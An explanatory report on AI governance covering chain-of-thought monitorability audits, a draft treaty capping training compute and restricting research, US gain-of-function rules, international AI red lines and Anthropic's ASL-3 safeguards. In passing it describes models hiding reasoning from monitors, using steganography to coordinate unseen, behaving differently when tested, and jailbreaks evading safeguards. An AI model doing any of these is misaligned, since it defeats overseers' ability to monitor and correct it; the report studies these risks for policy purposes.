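Testing the finished model isn't enough, since GPT-5.4 Thinking could have passed OpenAI's monitorability test even if training had suppressed a few rare but important statements. An outsider also can't work out how strong the training pressure was without knowing how much reinforcement learning the company did, which companies keep secret for commercial reasons.

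Inspecting the training itself is more promising. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have caught Anthropic's error that affected 8% of episodes. The chance that none of 100 random episodes would contain an error that common is about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error in Opus 4.6. An automatic check can cover far more episodes. The inspector changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is using the chain of thought.

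Depth is easier to verify because an inspector can calculate it from the design before training begins, but getting the design is difficult. The public knows about Astra's looping only from an anonymous source and from Pachocki's reply, which did not deny it. Redwood Research (2026) has proposed that companies regularly report, with outside verification, how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

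Both checks require someone independent inside the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged in September to admit evaluators with "employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Both companies have since announced arrangements with outside evaluators. Those evaluators could verify this rule only if they are allowed to read the grading code and the training records as well as use the model.

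### Why a gain in performance is no defence

After a developer trains a model against a monitor, a drop in the monitor's flags is no evidence that the training worked unless a measure the developer kept out of training also shows improvement.

The objection to unwritten reasoning is that people can see less of what the model is doing, and it applies even if the performance gain is real. Astra may be cheaper or better at hard problems because it loops, but a more capable model can also do more damage unseen. A regulator should not have to prove a gain before banning a technique. Under that requirement, a technique that stopped monitors from working would stay legal if it improved nothing, even though it would have no benefit to offset the loss of oversight.

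A performance gain could still count in a technique's favor if the rule weighed benefits against harms. The Frontier Model Forum takes this approach, and gives the example of a developer forgoing a slight increase in capability because it would make the model's reasoning much less legible. This implies that a large gain might justify a small loss of legibility. Hashim reports that some safety researchers disagree. They think no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because the first to do so weakens the norm for everyone.

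A practical argument for the stricter view is that a company weighing performance against oversight case by case, with competitors close behind, will tend to choose performance. It sees the performance gain at once in benchmark scores and running costs, while the loss of oversight is harder to quantify and may not become apparent until a monitor misses something serious.

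## A draft treaty that would restrict research because it improves AI

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, would restrict some research because it improves AI performance. Under most of the AI rules discussed so far, it makes no difference whether a technique does this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until people knew how to build such systems safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign.

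### The cap on training compute

A developer can make a model more capable by using more computing power or by finding better methods. Article IV of the draft restricts computing power. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips perform. This cap was below the frontier from the start, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

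Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to show the coalition all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but would limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

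To enforce the cap, the coalition would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could do small runs but would struggle to reach the cap.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They propose limiting compute instead, which inspectors can measure. This works only as long as a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability, and better methods get more capability from the same compute.

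### How a better technique loosens the cap

Suppose researchers find a technique that cuts the compute needed for any given capability tenfold. A run at the cap then produces a model that would formerly have taken 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap, and the developer has broken no limit. In general:

Equivalent compute under the old methods = compute used × efficiency gain

The coalition could respond by lowering the cap to 10²³, which would restore the old limit in monitored facilities. Unmonitored clusters are a bigger problem. Sixteen H100s could now train a model as capable as the old cap allowed in 73 days instead of two years. To restore the two-year timeline, the coalition would have to monitor every cluster larger than 1.6 H100s, or about $50,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues expect trouble finding clusters of even fewer than 100 H100s.

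The treaty's drafters use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later paper by one of them, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A single invention can also greatly reduce the compute needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

| Efficiency gain | Old-method equivalent of a run at the cap | Time for 16 H100s to match the old cap | Largest cluster that would still need two years |
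|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 3× (one year, lowest estimate) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 7.2× (the transformer) | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 101 days | 2.2 |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 73 days | 1.6 |
| 60× (one year, highest estimate) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 12 days | 0.3 |

These figures assume that a technique helps small and large runs equally, which may not be true of real techniques, but the trend is clear enough. In the last row, a single chip exceeds the limit, so a coalition would have to monitor individual machines.

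### What Article VIII would restrict

Because a cap on compute can't hold by itself, Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods of distributed training that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods optimised to evade the compute limits;
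- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The article would restrict research on training methods because of the performance gain expected from it. It has no separate test of harm, such as the health risk in WADA's criteria, because the drafters regard general capability as the danger. It would restrict research with a large enough expected gain even if the technique is transparent, its developer is careful and nobody has thought of a way to misuse it.

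Distributed training, which splits one run across many small clusters in different places, is on the list because the drafters object that inspectors would not see it. The entry does not require a performance gain, and distributed training may well be slower than training in a single data centre. Better chips raise concerns about both performance and evasion of oversight, since they speed up training and also use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

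Research on specific applications would stay legal, and the draft encourages it. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. People could keep using existing AI services. The coalition could also authorise training runs above the cap for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles.

However, a member state could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else to do so.

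### Who would draw the line, and who would check

The treaty would divide restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work, which could continue under monitoring. The Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's staff of experts, would decide which category research falls into and could change the definition of restricted research. The division would include a representative from each member state.

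If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This is much faster than amending the EU's list of prohibited practices, which takes new legislation. The procedure for ordinary changes needs more work, because Article VIII refers to the one in Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles whose definitions the technical body may propose changing.

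Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers near the boundary of restricted research and penalised those who crossed it. To assure countries that others were complying, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the coalition would track where people who had done restricted work were now employed. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

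Inspectors would also check the code for every run above 10²² FLOP against a whitelist of approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

The weakest part is the inspection of suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But that decision requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, as the draft expects both to do anyway.

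### Proving a gain means doing the research

Proving that a training technique works requires training a model with it. Article VIII would restrict that experiment if the technique turned out to produce a large gain, so whether a researcher was allowed to run it would depend on the result. If the coalition had to prove the gain before restricting the technique, someone would have to do the research first, and by then the technique would exist.

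Anti-doping rules cause a milder version of this problem by keeping elite athletes out of drug trials. Researchers can still test amateurs, and learning that a drug works does no damage in itself. A successful AI training experiment, however, produces what the treaty is meant to prevent, a method that others can copy.

Article VIII has no minimum size, so its restrictions can apply even to runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval under Article IV. A small test could also mislead the coalition, because some techniques help only large models.

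The draft avoids the circularity mainly by relying on prediction. It restricts research that "would" produce the gain, so the Research Controls division could decide from a description of the project. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the whitelist reverses the burden of proof. An unlisted technique is forbidden until the technical body approves it, so nobody has to show that it improves anything. A researcher who wanted approval would presumably have to show that the technique did not greatly increase general capability, which takes the same experiment as showing that it did. The controlled category could help by letting a few monitored researchers run the experiment and report the result to the division.

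The technical body could also test models that developers had trained within the limits. If new models kept getting better on the same amount of compute, it would know that methods were improving, though not necessarily which ones. That would help it decide whether to move the cap, but not whether to prohibit a particular project.

The draft treaty would not require proof of motive. It presumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. A company that exceeded the cap to build a better translation system would be treated the same as one that openly wanted to surpass human intelligence.

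### How the United States restricts pathogen research

American officials have faced a similar problem with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other agent new or stronger properties. Some of this work could make a pathogen more dangerous, but the only way to prove that conclusively would be to create the more dangerous pathogen. The government has therefore judged experiments largely by the results scientists expect.

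In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for influenza, SARS and MERS projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially identified 18 projects that might qualify and asked the scientists to assess their own work. According to answers to common questions that the U.S. government (2014) published that November, funding agencies decided unclear cases one at a time.

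Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) kept the words "reasonably anticipated", but projects that met that standard now faced a milder consequence, a special review before funding.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept the phrase. It also acknowledged that research can produce results nobody anticipated, and called for evaluation throughout a project. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

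The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It dropped the old phrase and defined the term as work that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but Reason (2025), an American magazine, reported in September that they had missed the deadline.

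The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. If experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", an independent body must review the project first. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules were built around a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on potential consequences.

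The review system was not ready when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all projects it had flagged on hold until it set its own requirements. Agencies had until November to publish their guidance, and the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place.

An AI rule could borrow the new wording, because its three tests apply at different times. A regulator can tell what a project "seeks" from the grant application, without judging whether the idea will succeed. "Substantial risk" requires a forecast, much as Article VIII does. "Achieves" covers unexpected results, and a scientist whose work may have unexpectedly met the definition must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If Article VIII also covered what a project seeks, the coalition could stop a team whose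 stated aim was to cut training compute tenfold, even if the plan looked unlikely to work.

The comparison is limited because the treaty would require governments to ban the research whoever paid for it, while the American policy is a condition on federal money and states that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. The U.S. government also tells reviewers to weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm, and treats an enhanced pathogen as dangerous only if the consequences could be serious.

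The biggest difference is how much research the standard would cover. Few biologists are trying to make a virus spread more easily, and NIH's first search found only 18 projects. A large share of AI researchers work on making models more capable or cheaper to train. A rule against work "reasonably anticipated" to improve general-purpose AI would cover much of the field.

### Objections, and how the drafters answer them

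The most obvious drawback is the loss of useful research, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue, however, that if the treaty limited only compute, capabilities could still grow through better methods. They hope to confine the damage mostly to AI, since specialised applications would remain legal.

That hope seems optimistic. A hospital may use a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records, and a cheaper way of training such models would help both the hospital and anyone trying to build superintelligence. Article VIII also has no general exemption for safety research, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. Whether losing such research is justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would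 justify the treaty. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 could accept all their reasoning about compute and still reject the plan.

Another objection is that the boundaries are vague. The drafters defend the numbers in Article IV partly because a figure prevents disputes over wording, but Article VIII relies on "significantly" and "dramatically" and gives no figures. Small improvements also add up. Twelve techniques that each make training 10% more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient, which is a typical year's progress by the lowest estimate, yet none looks dramatic alone. The coalition would have to either let such techniques erode the cap or regulate routine engineering.

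The drafters' notes also describe a broader ban than the treaty's text. Article VIII mentions methods for training, while the notes say the ban must also cover advances in how people run a finished model. The notes acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and anyone with access to a model can look for one.

The drafters respond that researchers could ask the Research Controls division which research is restricted. They compare the division to the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing and teaching AI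 methods would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

Some people would also continue in secret. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would notice a large project, with its many researchers and chips, and that most researchers would rather obey the law and keep their jobs. They are less confident about small projects, because a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors see classified programmes. Even a government that had no such programme would find it hard to convince its rivals of that.

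Finally, someone may discover an efficiency gain by accident. A team legally improving a model for reading X-rays could find that its technique also works on language models. The draft requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such discoveries. It does not say whether researchers who report one are safe from punishment, and reporting could end their own project. Containment would also be harder than in a biology laboratory, where staff can lock up or destroy a sample, because colleagues who have already heard the idea will still know it.

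### What delay does to the plan

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett examined how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, using this treaty as the model of what restraint would require. Barnett rated each threat by how easily governments could undo it. A refusal to accept international inspection is reversible because leaders can change their minds, but continued progress in methods is "almost impossible" to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget what they have published.

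Scher and colleagues chose the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP about a year ago. By the estimates Barnett cites, a run of that size would now match one that took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP then. DeepSeek used the lower figure for V3, so a cap that would have ruled out that model in 2025 may already allow one just as good. The drafters expected the cap to allow better models over time, which is partly why they set it so low. Methods would have to become 100 times as efficient for an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP to match what the cap allowed in 2025, which would take about four years at the slowest rate Barnett cites and 13 months at the fastest.

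Models that can do AI research themselves would make the treaty harder to enforce, because interviewing human researchers would achieve much less if software could find the next efficiency gain. Companies are competing to build such models, and some proposed international red lines would limit them directly. The coalition would also have to monitor how people used models, which is far harder than monitoring training, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. Even if a government deleted a model, it could not prove to another government that every copy was gone.

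Nobody knows how close any of these points of no return is, so Barnett advises governments to act before the evidence is clear. Irreversibility is a good reason not to wait for proof of danger, but it doesn't establish when restrictions should start. The same argument would have applied ten years ago, and restrictions have drawbacks from the day they begin.

Barnett's own recommendations are much milder than Article VIII. Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chip use, require companies to report on capabilities, and talk to China. These steps would make a cap easier to enforce later, but they would not slow progress in methods. The longer governments waited to agree on a cap, the lower they would therefore have to set it.

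## International red lines for AI capabilities

The draft superintelligence treaty would slow AI progress in general, but a larger campaign wants governments to prohibit a short list of specific things. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. It defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

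The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. But its organisers report that six subjects came up at all six of their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

One of those workshops took place at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the closed session, in which 76 experts from 16 countries identified seven domains. They combined manipulation and children's safety into one domain, and added one for autonomous control of critical infrastructure and another for human rights and justice. They agreed more on the domains than on specific red lines, which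 had "notable support" but not full consensus. The overlap between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because The Future Society helped run both exercises.

### What qualifies as a red line

Both texts reserve red lines for harm that is very severe and hard or impossible to reverse. The Global Call also says the lines should be clear and verifiable. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, similarly says that the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, the harm should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply everywhere. It adds that a good red line should be fairly hard to comply with, so that developers have to improve their safety engineering and can't just add a filter to the model's output.

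These criteria can conflict. Helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is among the most severe harms, but Russell's group concedes that such help is difficult to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows. Self-replication, in which a system copies itself without permission, is much easier to define, but a single copy may do no harm.

A performance gain is not among the criteria, although the wording of some lines implies one. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" if someone uses them to manipulate large populations. To enforce that, a regulator would have to measure persuasion. The Athens participants suggested uplift studies for the same purpose, comparing people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Their line on weapons is stricter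 and would forbid any answer that could help a malicious actor, even if a textbook contained the same information.

Several participants also objected to demands for proof. The psychological effects of manipulation vary between people and often appear late, so these participants thought the industry's insistence on "quantifiable evidence" could mean that nobody ever acts.

### Limits on systems and limits on people

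Russell's group separates unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which are things a system must not do even to fulfil a legitimate request, such as spying through a webcam. Governments usually enforce rules on use by punishing people afterwards, but they can enforce rules on behaviour beforehand through design requirements.

A limit on behaviour is not quite the same as a limit on capability, and the Global Call blurs the two by describing behaviours as what systems "can do". A model that is capable of giving instructions for making a nerve agent, but refuses every request for them, would meet a limit on behaviour while violating one on capability. The difference matters most for models that anyone can download, because a user may be able to remove the refusals with further training.

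Capability bans also remove useful skills, such as finding security flaws to fix them. The Global Call's example for hacking therefore targets the "uncontrolled release" of attack agents, including systems that find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The speed test depends on the defenders as well as the model, so a model that crosses the line this year could be acceptable next year if patching gets faster.

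A few of the Athens proposals concern oversight. One would ban deploying any model capable of steganography, hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, because models could use it to coordinate without a monitor noticing. Another would ban the technique of letting a model update its own weights while in use, because its abilities could then change faster than people can follow. Neither proposal depends on showing that the model performs better.

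### Proving that a capability is absent

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, places the burden of proof on developers. Under its proposal, policymakers and experts first define a red line precisely enough to test. If necessary, they begin by marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area. Before release, the developer must demonstrate that its system will not cross the line, or else redesign the system. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman took a similar position at a UN meeting in September, saying companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them.

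This is nearly the opposite of requiring proof of enhancement, because an inconclusive study would keep the model off the market.

The developer has the harder task, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester phrased the request badly, gave the model too few tools or stopped too soon. Even with a perfect tester, the arithmetic is discouraging. If a number of independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence:

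Highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failed attempts

After 3,000 failures, the true success rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, malicious users would succeed about 100 times in 100,000 attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failures.

The formula also wrongly assumes that attackers try the same sort of thing as testers. The article on the OECD site points out that people search deliberately for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to the worst case. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. After the developer has tested a model, users may connect it to better tools or train it further.

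Russell's group calls formal proof the gold standard for software. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program can never do a certain thing, but it requires an exact definition of that thing. It might be possible to define precisely what counts as a system copying its own weights to another computer, but it is far harder to define what counts as helping someone make a biological weapon.

A more realistic standard is the safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. To argue that a model lacks a capability, the developer might start by naming a step that every route to the harm requires. Testers would then take a version of the model without its refusals, train it on relevant material, give it good tools and measure how far it falls short of completing that step. A successful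 case would show that a determined effort failed by a wide margin, though not that the capability is absent. The developer would also state the assumptions behind the case so that outside critics could challenge them.

The article compares this to nuclear power, where operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they start a reactor. The comparison is only partly apt. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into failures of individual parts, such as pumps and valves, and estimate how likely each one is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method assumes people can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is a poor assumption for language models in open-ended settings.

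The article accepts that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance, but argues that the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. This position is coherent, but it would turn a list of narrow prohibitions into something close to a moratorium on the most capable models. A weaker standard would avoid this. A small model that fails at undergraduate chemistry could pass because it lacks the prohibited capability. A more capable model would need evidence that its safeguards work, and the red line would then function as a release condition.

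### How much of this is already law

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines whether national rules could form the basis of an international agreement. It covers the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of the 20 is home to a developer of the most advanced models. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They coded each provision separately and recorded searches that found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

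Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern a harmful result. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

Only 54% of the prohibitions fall within the Athens domains, and 43% within the Global Call's narrower six. The gap is mainly due to the EU's bans on surveillance, which belong under human rights. The prohibitions match the proposed red lines least where the potential harm is greatest. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and none on offensive hacking or on autonomous control of infrastructure. More provisions address loss of control, but nearly three quarters of them are in documents from the United Arab Emirates, and jurisdictions address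 it in quite different ways. For instance, an Emirati ethics text says AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while an Indian guideline requires human approval for critical actions.

Provisions for enforcement are also limited. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach, and the absolute bans are the least likely to specify this. Tests of human uplift appear in only two documents, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a British description of how the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models.

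The study probably understates how much law there is. It leaves out defence and national security, where rules on weapons and hacking are most likely to be. It also excludes most laws that don't mention AI, so it would not count a criminal ban on making biological weapons, even though the ban applies to someone who uses a chatbot to make them. The Athens participants saw those older bans as an opportunity, and several suggested extending existing weapons treaties to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating a new one. The sample also omits the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. Still, these omissions do not easily explain why the governments studied have written no thresholds, which a capability rule needs.

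### What AI researchers think of one such line

Red lines on loss of control may be the hardest to put into words. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about such lines. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from non-profits and other firms.

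Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to address it. Even supporters expected difficulties. A forecasting researcher described what Field and colleagues call the specification problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to prevent.

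If a treaty forbade a model to change its own weights, a company could comply while its model designed the experiments, wrote the code and chose the training data for its successor, as long as an employee started the training. A broader rule against AI contributing to AI development would close that gap, but it would also cover the coding assistants programmers use every day. The Athens participants met the same problem, noting that developers were already using AI to train and improve other AI, so a limit set at any point would look arbitrary.

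The interviewees also worried that governments might draw a line too early and block something harmless, or draw it too late to be useful. One company researcher thought any threshold set in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another called verification a nightmare. Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

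A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes stop the wrong thing, but outsiders can see whether a company has broken it, and the company can't argue its way around it case by case.

The interviews are more useful for these arguments than for judging how common each view is. Only about one in seven people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field and colleagues also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is milder than a ban.

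Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. If a rule applied only at release, a company that never released such a model would never have to prove anything about it, so a red line on automated research would have to apply during development.

### Banning an outcome or banning what leads to it

Some campaigners would avoid the specification problem by banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defining it by the outcome they fear, as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a blog post by a lawyer, objects that such a law could not take effect until the harm had occurred, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

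A rule can refer to an outcome and still apply before the outcome occurs if it is based on what experts expect, as American rules on pathogen research are. This is harder to do for AI. Virologists can often agree on whether a mutation is likely to make a virus more transmissible, but AI researchers disagree enormously about whether any given model could lead to extinction, so a company's lawyers could easily find an expert to testify that its model could not.

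The lawyer's alternative is to ban precursors, the identifiable steps that come before the harm. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* credits this approach for the success of nuclear treaties and recommends clear thresholds with strict liability, so that a developer who crosses one is liable regardless of intent. Such a law would leave out the word "knowingly" found in Tennessee's training bill. Nuclear inspectors can use concrete figures, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, because plutonium is rare, detectable and necessary for that kind of weapon. Nobody has identified an ingredient of dangerous AI with all three properties, although large clusters of chips come closest.

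The usual objection to a list of prohibitions is that developers can design around it. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, named certain firearms and defined others by features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling rifles that fired in the same way. An AI developer could similarly stay just below a limit on computing power, or leave material out of training so that its model scored badly on the one test used to decide whether it was prohibited.

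A list of prohibited AI techniques would benefit from a catch-all clause. The anti-doping list follows many of its named drugs with a ban on other substances that have a similar chemical structure or biological effect, so a chemist can't evade it by slightly altering a molecule. An AI list could likewise cover any technique with a similar effect to a listed one. A regulator would then need evidence of effect only for unlisted techniques. That seems sensible, since a developer can read the list but can't be certain how a regulator will judge a resemblance.

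### Where the talks stand

Governments have not agreed on a general set of red lines, with less than four weeks left before the Global Call's deadline. The clearest one so far dates from 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. It limits what governments do with AI, so nobody has to test a model to comply.

Support for going further grew this autumn. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, more than 20 national leaders backed a proposal from Norway and Finland for mandatory independent testing before companies deploy new frontier models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the proposal also asks UN members to explore an institution that could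 "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is much weaker than a prohibition, which may have made the proposal easier to support. Singapore's foreign minister suggested considering a UN framework convention, the model governments used for climate change.

The United States is opposed, and Donald Trump told the UN that Washington would resist any "globalist scheme of control". In September he brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed only on a hotline for warning each other of high-risk incidents. China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish proposal, but its ambassador called for a global framework based on consensus.

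Talks on a single domain have also been difficult. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which the UN has discussed since 2013. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Athens participants also thought a comprehensive treaty was unlikely for now. They preferred to put red lines into government purchasing rules, sector regulations and model laws that countries could adapt.

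UN Secretary-General António Guterres in effect set a later date when he asked member states, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's own call to action was mainly about investing in AI capacity in poorer countries. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed shared baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Negotiators would need those methods before they could enforce a capability line. Leaders of the G20 major economies meet in the United States on 14 and 15 December, the last of the events that the Athens participants identified as opportunities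 to advance red lines in 2026.

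## Restricting models before misuse has been shown to become easier

Governments have not agreed on a red line against AI help with biological weapons, but some AI companies already restrict their own models to prevent such help. They began in 2025, before anyone had shown that a model made these weapons easier to produce. The companies act on the potential for misuse, and the relevant improvement is in what a wrongdoer could do with the model rather than in the model's own scores.

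### Safeguards for a model that might be dangerous

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Earlier models had only needed AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-3, but was applying it anyway.

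The policy places the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company must move up a safety level if a model reaches a threshold or if it has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below it, so an inconclusive test also requires the move. Anthropic had been able to clear its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, it could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing before it had such a model because it expected one soon.

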